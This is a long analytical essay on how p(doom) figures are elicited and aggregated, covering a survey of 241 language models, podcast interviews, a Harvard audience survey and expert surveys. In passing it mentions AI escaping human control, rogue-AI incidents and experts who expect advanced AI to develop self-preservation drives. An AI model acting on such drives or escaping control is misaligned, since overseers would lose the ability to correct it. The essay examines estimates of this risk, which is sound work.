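Kauk asked language models for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a question copied word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kauk also asked each model for a 90% confidence interval, the most likely cause from four options, and a brief justification. The models had no web access. Kauk ran each model five times at every available reasoning setting, making 3,330 requests at a cost of about $35.

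| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |

The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did, partly because each model's entry is an average of several answers, while each researcher answered once. Averaging reduces random variation, and single answers from the same model varied a good deal. Judging by Kauk's reliability figures, using one answer per model would raise the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from 4.6 points to roughly 6. The researchers' standard deviation was 23 points, so most of the difference would remain.

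Estimates from models released after early March 2026 were even closer together than those from older models, but no higher. A typical model's estimate rose with price, from 7.0% at the cheap end of the range to 13.2% at the expensive end. Setting a model to reason for longer hardly changed its estimate, though it raised the upper end of its range. Loss of control over AI was the chosen cause in 88% of answers at the models' usual settings.

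Kauk concludes that the shared answer is unlikely to be an independent judgement. He thinks it plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers align their models. His evidence is the narrow spread of answers and the explanations, 18% of which contained words such as "survey", "experts" or "researchers".

Kauk didn't test this hypothesis. Mentions of experts in a model's output may refer only to their disagreement, and a model's estimate may reflect experts' figures even if its output never mentions them. It is also unclear which published figure the models would be repeating. The models' median of 10% is twice the researchers' median and well below the researchers' mean, but it matches the median for the 2022 question about control and the lower ends of Hinton's and Amodei's ranges. A model could also produce 10% for the same reason a podcast guest might,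 because it is a convenient round number for something unlikely but serious.

Kauk suggests removing published estimates from a model's training data and checking whether its answer changes. If the answer were still 10%, the tables and surveys would not fully explain it. He also considers whether newer models' answers are based partly on information about their own abilities, but says his results don't show this.

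In the meantime, he warns, AI systems may give the impression of a consensus on AI risk that doesn't exist among people. If the models learned their p(doom) from the same articles and surveys, asking a second chatbot adds almost no new evidence, but someone who asks several and gets about 10% from each could easily take that for confirmation.

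## Whether a number given on air is a considered belief

Kauk asked all 241 of his language models the same carefully worded question, but a podcast guest may hear only "What's your p(doom)?" and have to work out what the host means before answering.

### How hosts ask

Lina Khan gave her 15% in 2023, while she was head of the FTC, on the New York Times technology podcast *Hard Fork*. Her row in the public table of 39 people has no date and no footnote. Readers can't tell from it whether the hosts, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, defined doom, set a deadline or mentioned their own figures. (Roose's row has 5–15% and Newton's has 5%.)

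P(doom) was one topic among many in Lex Fridman's June 2025 interview with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* also covers search advertising, the Chrome browser and the merger of Google's AI teams. According to the Spanish-language newspaper El Cronista, Fridman explained the term as the probability that AI destroys civilisation and put his own figure at about 10%. Pichai acknowledged the danger but didn't give a figure.

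Pichai said he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios, but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Windows Central quotes this accurately under a headline in which he claims that the probability of existential doom is pretty high. By "underlying", he may have meant the risk before anyone responds, because he expected humanity to rally against the danger. Suppose the risk is 40% if nobody responds, and there is a 75% chance that people respond and prevent the disaster. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. Someone could consistently believe both figures, but only the 10% would be a p(doom).

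The forum user who searched 392 podcast episodes later wrote that Pichai "also estimates ~10%". That figure was probably Fridman's. This mistake is easy to make when a host states his own figure while asking for a guest's, especially for someone who finds the passage by searching for "p(doom)".

Even a precise question can get an offhand answer. In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for the probability that she herself would die from AI before 2100. Her reply, which If Anyone Builds It quotes, was "off the top of my head, I would say like 20 percent or something". Her wording suggests that she put little work into the number. It also isn't quite a p(doom), because she could die in an AI disaster that most people survive, or die of something else before an AI disaster that kills everyone.

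Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, asks for guests' p(doom) as a fixed part of the show and puts a trademark sign after "What's Your P(Doom)?" in his chapter lists. In an episode with two Hollywood producers, he gave each of them a chapter of more than five minutes for her answer. One of them, Sophie, said she thought people would die but that AI wouldn't wipe everyone out, a distinction that a single percentage would not have shown.

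### Destiny's answers

In February 2026, Shapira interviewed Steven Bonnell, a political streamer known as Destiny, in *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*. Destiny said at the start that he hadn't read deeply into the arguments on either side. Shapira asked for "a wild guess" and told him he could be off by a factor of ten.

Destiny asked what doom meant, what the timeframe was and whether the question covered only AI. Shapira called doom "a variable definition" and suggested defining it as the permanent end of humanity's future. He didn't set a timeframe, and he let Destiny include other causes. About half a minute after the question, Destiny gave figures for two events he had defined himself. He gave several more figures over the next hour.

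| Time | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0:03 | Human extinction from any cause within 100 years | Under 1% |
| 0:03 | More than 90% of people dead, from any cause, within 100 years | Probably under 5% |
| 0:22 | A powerful, immoral AI disempowers humanity within ten years | Probably under 1% |
| 0:49 | A major warning from AI in the next five to ten years | Under 5%, then 15–25% |
| 0:50 | People keep AI under control after such a warning | 90% |
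| 0:59 | AI doom within 20 years | 5% |
| 1:04 | His p(doom) after seeing a destructive AI event | 20 or 30 points higher |

The public table lists the 5%, which is less well defined than the first two answers because Shapira specified 20 years but didn't repeat what counted as doom.

If Destiny meant extinction by "doom" throughout, he changed his mind a great deal. He began by putting the risk from all causes at less than 1% over a century, and ended by putting the risk from AI alone at 5% over 20 years. At a constant rate, a 5% risk over 20 years comes to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, over a century. If "doom" also covers futures in which people survive but are not in control, the change may have been smaller.

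His answers about warnings are inconsistent. If people have a 90% chance of keeping control after a warning, the chance of doom at that point should be about 10%. But he later said that a hacking incident or a physically destructive event would raise his p(doom) by 20 or 30 points, which would take it from 5% to 25–35%.

Yet both answers fit the final 5% better than the opening "less than one percent". A 15–25% chance of a warning multiplied by a 10% chance of doom afterwards gives 1.5–2.5%. With a 25–35% chance of doom afterwards, the result is about 4–9%. Neither calculation includes a catastrophe that comes without warning. An hour of discussion may therefore have brought Destiny's overall estimate closer to his other beliefs, which is a good reason to change it.

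Those other beliefs are harder to trace. Destiny said he was "literally just kind of vibing it out", based on not having seen AI do anything that looked like a threat to humanity. He reached 15–25% after arguing that AI might already have influenced American politics, swearing at Shapira, and complaining that he didn't grasp the fundamentals. He explained his 90% by saying he had to be optimistic about the human race because he was human, which is a reason to hope for a good outcome but doesn't make one more likely.

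Shapira may also have pushed the figure up. Earlier, he had asked why Destiny wasn't at 1% or more. When Destiny said 5%, Shapira cheered and told him he had reached the lower edge of the "sane zone" of 5% to 95%. Destiny hadn't heard that cutoff earlier in the interview, but he could tell that a higher number would please his host. In his closing statement, Destiny said his position was conceptually still much the same.

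### Whether people act on the number

Destiny suggested judging people's stated beliefs by how they act. He told Shapira that people may say something is statistically likely to be very bad, but "you're not acting like it". He thought many people accepted the danger intellectually without feeling it.

Shapira's own p(doom) is 50% over about 25 years, and he saves for retirement and is raising children. These choices are consistent with his estimate, since at 50% his savings still have an even chance of being useful. He told Destiny that if his p(doom) were 99%, he would borrow a million dollars now and owe ten million later, because he would probably never have to repay it. At 99% the expected repayment is $100,000, but at 50% it is $5 million, so he has good reason to refuse such a loan. His behaviour is evidence against a belief near 99%, but it doesn't help much in telling 50% from 20%.

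The number has also been stable. In July 2026, on the investing podcast Milk Road AI, Shapira (2026) again gave about 50%, this time by 2050. He then explained that he "really just mean[s] a double-digit probability". The stable part of his view is that the risk is at least 10%, and he uses 50% as a convenient way to say so.

His interviewer, LG Doucet, asked how to work out his own p(doom). Shapira began by asking for the chance of a nuclear apocalypse, and Doucet said 10% by 2050. Shapira called this "quite calibrated" and said his own figure was roughly 1% a year, which comes to about 21% over 24 years, about twice Doucet's answer. Shapira then mentioned surveys and forecasts of AI doom that he put at around 15%. Doucet moved on to an advertisement without giving a figure for AI. If he had given one, it would have followed Shapira's 50%, 10% and 15%, and listeners would have had trouble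 telling how much of it was his.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

A figure of 50% needs particular care. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin studied surveys that let people write in any probability, where answers can pile up at 50. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), they argued that some of these people use "fifty-fifty" as an everyday phrase for not knowing, rather than to mean that the event is as likely as not.

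Destiny made a similar observation. Most people know 0%, 50% and 100%, he said, and very sophisticated people sometimes know 25% and 75%.

Three people in the public table are listed at exactly 50%. Christiano broke his figure down into separate outcomes, so it isn't just a way of saying "I don't know", though he also said that his answer changed from day to day. A footnote describes Geoffrey Irving's 50% as a reflection of his personal uncertainty, which could mean either a considered estimate or "I don't know". Emad Mostaque's figure is harder to classify. In the statement that If Anyone Builds It quotes, he calls it "a coin toss" whether systems more capable than people wipe us all out, over "an undefined time period". He adds that the current approach to building AI makes matters worse, which is a reason for worry but doesn't explain why his figure is 50% rather than 30% or 70%.

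An interviewer can ask follow-up questions to find out whether "50%" is an estimate or a way of saying "I don't know". Someone who says 50% for doom at any time should usually give a lower number for doom by 2035, and a still lower one for extinction by 2035. If all three answers are 50%, the person probably doesn't know. The interviewer can also ask separately about extinction, survival without control, and a good future. These outcomes exclude one another, so three answers of 50% can't all be right, because they add up to 150%.

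### Before and after a talk at Harvard

"Roughly a coin flip" was also in the middle of the responses at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience twice, about an hour apart, for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was also the speaker, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated.

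Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

Both surveys used the question about extinction or severe disempowerment that Kauk put to his models, but respondents had to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded and choose from seven ranges. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89 people.

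| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Raised | Unchanged | Lowered | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person new to the topic | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

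The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares use the middle of each range, so their summary gives a rise from 50% to 70%. But the average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people didn't change their answer.

The unchanged answers are mild evidence that people had real opinions before they arrived. The evidence is only mild because people could remember what they had chosen an hour earlier, and because the ranges are so wide that someone who moved from 41% to 59% would count as unchanged.

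Newcomers changed their estimates most. People with different levels of familiarity gave similar estimates before the event, so the gap between them opened during the evening. If an hour can shift a newcomer's estimate by 12 points, a first answer on a podcast probably depends a good deal on which arguments the guest has heard lately. The self-described experts didn't follow the pattern, but only two of them changed their estimates, too few to establish a trend.

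People also became more confident, especially the newcomers, whose average confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Those who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence too. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people updated their beliefs, but people may also have felt more confident because an articulate speaker made a hard subject seem clearer. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk straight after the talk, though the survey was anonymous.

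The study had no comparison group that took the survey twice without hearing Soares, or that heard an equally capable optimist. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, so the new estimates may not have lasted. The people who came had chosen a talk about AI killing everyone. Their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which didn't ask anyone to assume unimpeded development. "Harvard audience puts AI doom at 70%" would therefore be a poor headline, even though each word has some basis in the study.

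### Dan Hendrycks's move from 20% to over 80%

An estimate can change and still be reliable, because people should revise their estimates when they learn something. Someone whose estimate never changes may just have stopped thinking about it.

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. If Anyone Builds It quotes his statement, which gives no reason for the change. In odds, 20% is one to four and 80% is four to one, a sixteenfold increase. To justify that increase, Hendrycks would need evidence 16 times as likely in a world heading for doom as in one that isn't. Four independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely in the doomed world, would be enough.

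The change in Hendrycks's figure is much larger than the fourfold swing in odds that Christiano described from one day to another, so normal daily variation is unlikely to explain it unless Hendrycks's views are less steady than Christiano's. Hendrycks also volunteered the old figure, which suggests that he was keeping track. But readers can't check whether he meant the same event by "doom" both times.

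Probability theory limits how often an estimate should rise from 20% to 80%. If you now give an event a 20% chance, you can't consistently think there is more than a one in four chance that learning more will raise your estimate to 80%. Otherwise that possibility alone would contribute more than 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, to your present estimate. One person can have excellent reasons for such a change. But if half the researchers who said 20% in 2021 had reached 80% two years later, their original figures would look too low, or their new ones too high.

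Bengio's change of mind is easier to assess because he explained that he now expected superhuman AI much sooner. Other revisions come with a vivid title and less explanation. Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* features Liam Robins, a student whose figure more than doubled during the show, from 3% to 8%. In Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, the economist Noah Smith returns to explain a tenfold rise. A tenfold rise is hard to interpret without the starting point, because going from 0.1% to 1% is also tenfold.

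According to the chapter list for Smith's episode, AI agents contributed to his position, and one chapter is called "Why Incidents of Rogue AI Lower P(Doom)". Destiny had said that such an incident would raise his figure by 20 or 30 points. Both reactions can make sense. An incident shows that AI is dangerous, which should raise the estimate, but it may also frighten governments into acting, which should lower it. A person with a considered estimate ought to be able to say, if asked before an incident, which effect they expect to be stronger.

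### Whether anyone has grounds for a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that even carefully prepared probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can often justify a probability by counting similar past events or using a tested theory, but they have neither here. They have to rely on their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no special evidence behind it that would oblige anyone else to accept it. A good record on elections or wars may not make a forecaster reliable about an event that has never happened.

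Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended probabilities that don't rest on frequencies in an essay the same year. He argued that a probability doesn't have to reflect how much the person giving it knows. You would give a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, and also for a biased coin if you didn't know which way it was biased. He also noted that some people are consistently better than others at forecasting one-off events, so their numbers must contain some information. Someone who refuses to give a number will usually say "unlikely" or "a real possibility" instead, which expresses the same kind of judgement less clearly.

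Alexander's coin example doesn't justify saying "fifty-fifty" about doom when you don't know. Those odds make sense for a coin because nothing favours either side, but doom and survival aren't interchangeable in that way. Someone could just as well divide the future into extinction, permanent loss of control and neither, give each a third, and end up with a 67% chance of doom.

A number can express a belief without being based on a frequency, as Alexander argues, so the lack of data doesn't show that Khan or Destiny was insincere. But sincerity doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt the number, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Their objection is a weaker reason for governments to ignore the risk, because deciding to do nothing also depends on a judgement that the danger is small. A government can ask for the reasons behind both judgements.

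Calculating a figure doesn't remove the problem. In Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (February 2026), the blogger Matthew Adelstein came on the show with a p(doom) of 2.6%, which he had worked out from a chain of steps. Shapira replied that the method might commit the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", in which people give each step a moderate probability without fully imagining that all the earlier ones have happened. For example, six steps at 55% each multiply to about 2.8%. If the last five each deserve 80% once the earlier steps have happened, the total is 0.55 × 0.8⁵, or about 18%.

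Adelstein's figure could still be right, and the later steps are sometimes unlikely. His approach, like Bengio's formula, has the advantage that Shapira could challenge a particular step, whereas with Destiny he could only ask again at the end.

### Yudkowsky, King and the single number

Eliezer Yudkowsky is listed at more than 95%, but he has long disliked turning intuitions into percentages. In his 2008 essay *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*, he advised against using "non-numerical procedures" to produce what look like numerical probabilities. "Numbers should come from numbers", he wrote. He has also said that forcing his intuitions into odds may do violence to his own mind.

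The best argument for his view is that a number leaves out the reasoning behind it, so two people who both say 20% may assume they agree and stop talking. They would learn more by comparing how they expect AI to develop.

Numbers make contradictions visible, and following Yudkowsky's advice would lose that advantage. Destiny's optimism about surviving a warning and his alarm at the thought of one both sound reasonable in words, and only the percentages show that they conflict. He could have used that conflict to work out which one he believed.

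Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. Their answers show what they want done, and people who disagree about the odds sometimes find they support the same measures. But the question needs as many definitions as p(doom) does. The person answering has to know whether the policy is for one country or all of them, and whether "prevent" means reducing the risk to 10%, 1% or zero, which brings a probability back in.

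Isaac King complains that "p(doom)" has too many meanings for a single figure to be useful. The interview with Destiny supports him, since Destiny had to ask for the definition and the period and then set most of the terms himself. Giving a separate figure for each outcome may help. Destiny's two opening answers, one for extinction and one for mass death, took him less than half a minute and are clearer than most rows in the table. An interviewer with time for only one question could ask for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050.

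### Small talk and alarm

Harford doubts that many forecasts are attempts to predict the future. He thinks their most common use is small talk. Saying who will win the Champions League starts a conversation and feels more intelligent than discussing the weather. Other forecasts are bids for attention or reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, had mediocre methods but did well by advertising the predictions that came true.

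Harford also tells of an astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to execute. When asked to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king. He had an obvious motive for giving that answer whether or not he believed it.

*Doom Debates* combines both uses to some extent. The question opens the conversation, and a change in the answer can supply the episode's title. But a motive for speaking doesn't show that the speaker is insincere. Someone who mentions rain to fill a silence usually expects rain. The motive matters more when it favours one answer over another, as the astrologer's did. Destiny had a small incentive to finish higher than he started. Hubinger had reasons to keep quiet, but he said in public that his own employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

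A forecast can also be accurate and still not help. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully predicted the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider that it might take the form of laptops and games consoles. A correct p(doom) would have the same weakness, because a 10% risk from engineered viruses calls for different precautions than a 10% risk from a gradual loss of control. Harford says some forecasts do help people make decisions, such as those for traffic and weather, where there is plenty of data. But he doubts whether the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI. On Shapira's show, it did begin one that lasted an hour, mostly about how AI might escape control and what people could do in response.

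If Anyone Builds It is harsher about the habit and more willing to draw a conclusion from it. In its footnote on p(doom), it says that people in Silicon Valley trade their numbers like baseball cards and that the figures may be nowhere near reality. It then asks readers to treat these people as experts reporting "a genuine emergency".

These positions are compatible if the numbers are meant to signal serious danger rather than measure it precisely. The website's threshold is a 5% chance of killing everyone, so a researcher's figure could be badly wrong and still be on the alarming side of it. But the numbers are a useful signal only if they would be lower when the danger was lower. Everyone the website quotes also signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, so its page can't show how many experts aren't alarmed. An answer also counts for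 more if the speaker would defend its rough size later, with no host to please. Hinton stands by the rough size of his, even if it is a wild guess. Destiny's 5% only just reaches the threshold, and an hour earlier he had put the chance of extinction from all causes over a century below 1%.

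## Whether averaging the figures misleads

Averaging the 39 figures in Wikipedia's table requires picking a type of average, turning each range into a single number and assuming that everyone was answering the same question. Each of these steps can change the result severalfold.

### Three averages of the same figures

Suppose three people give 0.01%, 10% and 95%, which is roughly the distance from Yann LeCun's row to Eliezer Yudkowsky's. The mean is

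(0.01 + 10 + 95) / 3 ≈ 35%.

The median, or middle figure, is 10%. People who combine forecasts sometimes use the geometric mean of the odds instead. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the three figures become about 0.0001, 0.111 and 19. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives

(0.0001 × 0.111 × 19)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0595,

which converts back to a probability of 0.0595/1.0595, or about 5.6%. A writer could truthfully report the average as 35%, 10% or 5.6%.

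The mean depends almost entirely on the highest figure, since the 95% contributes nearly 32 of the 35 percentage points. LeCun's asteroid comparison implies something closer to one in a million than 0.01%, but entering 0.0001% for him leaves the mean at 35%. The same change lowers the geometric mean of the odds from 5.6% to 1.3%.

The geometric mean is just as sensitive to very high figures. Replacing the 95% with Roman Yampolskiy's 99.999999% raises the arithmetic mean by less than two percentage points but takes the geometric mean to 91%. And if any entry is exactly 0%, as Marc Andreessen's is, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other figures.

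Averaging odds works well when an extreme figure reflects strong evidence, because the difference between 1% and 0.01% is then meaningful. But Grady Booch's "c. 0%" reflects a joke about oxygen molecules. For a long table of offhand remarks, the median is the safest choice because no single entry can move it far. With only three people, the median is fragile too. If LeCun is removed, it becomes 52.5%.

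### What to enter for "10–90%"

Jan Leike accepted a range of 10–90% from his interviewer, and Holden Karnofsky used the same range to criticise other people's confidence. Replacing the range with its midpoint, 50%, makes it look as if both men think doom is as likely as not.

Suppose someone averages their two rows with a third person's 5%. The mean is 35% using the midpoints, about 8% using the lower ends, and about 62% using the upper ends. The three rows therefore support only a mean somewhere between about 8% and 62%, a range too wide to be much use.

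One-sided bounds are even harder to average. Evan Hubinger's ">10%" becomes 10% if someone drops the sign, or 55% if they take the midpoint between 10% and 100%. Taking the midpoint also turns the ">0%" recorded for Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis into 50%, the same as Paul Christiano's figure. Leaving these entries out avoids inventing numbers, but then the average covers only people willing to be specific.

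### Counting one opinion twice

Suppose three people have studied the evidence separately and privately believe 60%, 5% and 10%. The mean of their views is 25%. The person at 60% then defers to the other two and tells an interviewer 15%. A fourth person, who hasn't studied the question, hears the interview and repeats the 15%. The mean of the published figures is

(15 + 5 + 10 + 15) / 4 ≈ 11%.

The average has fallen by more than half, though nobody has discovered anything new about AI. One way to get from 60% to 15% is to give each colleague's view three times the weight of your own:

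(60 + 3 × 5 + 3 × 10) / 7 = 15.

If she did that, her own reading of the evidence has a weight of only about 7% in the published average, and each colleague's has about 46%. Equal weights would have been 33% each.

Deferring like this can be sensible for one person. Geoffrey Hinton does it, and Elon Musk has in turn cited Hinton. But it distorts the group's average by counting the colleagues' opinions twice, once under their own names and again in her estimate. Anyone pooling estimates should ask for independent impressions and leave out people who are only passing on a number, which in this example restores the 25% figure.

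### Three people who agree

Now suppose three researchers agree about everything. Each sees a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2100, a 40% chance that it takes over if it arrives, and an even chance that a takeover kills everyone. Different hosts ask them different questions:

- One gives 10% for human extinction by 2100.
- Another gives 20% for an AI takeover by 2100.
- The last gives 40% for a takeover if superintelligence arrives.

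The mean of the three figures is about 23%, which isn't an estimate of any one outcome, and none of the three people would recognise it as their own. A reader would also think they disagree by a factor of four, when they share the same beliefs and were answering different questions. Adding a thousand more people with those beliefs wouldn't help, because the average would depend only on how often interviewers asked each question.

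Matching figures can also mislead when they refer to different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a 10% estimate from Hinton that AI will kill all humans, potentially within a decade, and another 10% estimate from more than 270 experts. But the experts were estimating the chance of over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, without further safeguards. A bad enough cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone.

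A chart can show such figures together without averaging them. On the p(doom) chart in Globaia's *How It Could Go*, the shape of each marker shows which of four questions the person was answering: whether AI will kill everyone, end or permanently subjugate humanity, escape our control, or turn out very badly. Globaia also removed figures it couldn't trace to the person's own words.

### Who gets into the average

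The public tables draw heavily on podcasts and news reports, so a person's view usually appears in them only if somebody asks for it, the person answers, and an editor finds the answer worth publishing.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had so far published 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded.

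An average can mislead when worried researchers are more likely to answer a survey. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 900 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 2% and the other 100 put it at 50%. The mean for all 1,000 is 6.8%. If a tenth of the first group and half of the second answer the survey, the replies come from 90 people at 2% and 50 people at 50%, with a mean of about 19%. If a reporter then quotes only the alarming answers, the figure readers see is 50%.

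An average of p(doom) figures leaves out people who reject the question. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable or they resemble religious arguments. Someone who holds that view has no number to contribute, so one of the strongest forms of disagreement has no effect on the average.

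Selection can favour optimists as well as pessimists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could raise or lower risk estimates, since a researcher who expects very powerful AI might fear it more or think it will be wonderful.

### Asking everyone the same question

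Surveys can avoid several of these problems. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and AI Impacts paid respondents so that interest in the subject wouldn't be the only reason to reply.

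AI Impacts randomly gave each person one of three versions of a question about extinction or severe disempowerment. The general version, which Julian Kauk later copied to question his language models, had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The version with a 100-year limit had the same median and a mean of 14.4%.

The survey's mean is about three times its median because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. IFLScience called the survey's 5% median the "mean prediction", which makes the mean look much lower than it was. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) gives a more informative summary of the spread, reporting that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

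The next survey closed in December 2024, but its results did not come out until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. About 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used.

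Globaia correctly notes that the median doubled between the two surveys, but opinion probably changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their answers. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents in the later survey gave at least 10%, just enough to put the median at 10%. The mean for the general question rose by about an eighth.

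In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters and experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. All of them estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, so their figures refer to the same event and deadline. According to Globaia and Shendruk, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among experts on existential risk in general.

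Respondents disagreed even when the event was defined. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and Shendruk reports that answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%. An overall average would depend partly on how many people the organisers had invited from each group.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. He found two clusters of belief. Experts in one see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that we can always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts in the other expect advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation.

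When experts divide into camps, an average can describe a position that hardly anyone holds. If half say 1% and half say 60%, the mean is 30.5%. Field's respondents averaged 3.13, close to neutral, on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, but safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry 3.57.

His sample has its own selection problem, because only about 10% of the people he emailed replied and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship. He also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to look them up.

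| Study | Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | 1,321 AI researchers | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | About a quarter of the 2,778 researchers | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same, no deadline | Part of a sample of 1,580 AI researchers | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
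| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 169 forecasters and experts | Medians of 0.38%, 3% and 4.75%, depending on the group |
| Field, 2025 | Agreement with nine statements, no probability | 111 AI experts | 77% agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| AIRO, reported by Harford in 2026 | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | AI forecasters | Under 5% |

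### What good sampling leaves unsolved

An excess of worried respondents doesn't explain the AI Impacts survey results. AI Impacts checked this by looking only at people in the 2023 survey who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The 85% who never replied could still differ from respondents in some other way.

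Wording is a bigger problem. In the third version of the 2023 question, the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10%. The median for the broader question was 5%, even though it covered every way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, including loss of control. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The narrower wording may have given respondents a story that was easy to imagine.

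The later survey has a similar oddity on another subject. The researchers surveyed gave 2042 as the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey don't fully understand the 56-year gap.

The event in the survey question is also broader than many headlines suggest. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes January 2024 headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but the question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% was for literal extinction, though it sees some evidence that the share was low.

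A figure of 5% also does not mean that researchers worry most about extinction. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question, according to Portfolio. The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of disaster at 5% or 10% and still spend more time worrying about misinformation.

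In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They judged each method by its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its accessibility to small research groups and the usefulness of its results. They found no single best method, and complained that researchers often repeated poorly made estimates when better ones existed. By these criteria, averaging a public table of figures does well on accessibility, because anyone can do it in a minute, but poorly on rigour and uncertainty.

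Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use structured methods, such as the Delphi technique, more often. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates, see a summary of what the others said and why, and then revise their own. They all answer the same question and have a chance to notice arguments they had missed. But the final answers are no longer independent, so agreement at the end is weaker evidence than the same agreement at the start.

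A Delphi panel's results also depend on who is on the panel. The experts in NDTV's report appear to be the panel of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which had 272 members. All but three had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Only nine said they worked at frontier AI companies, and two said they were in Africa. These are sensible people to ask about how AI might cause harm, but the panel probably includes few people who think the risks are trivial, because such people seldom spend years studying them.

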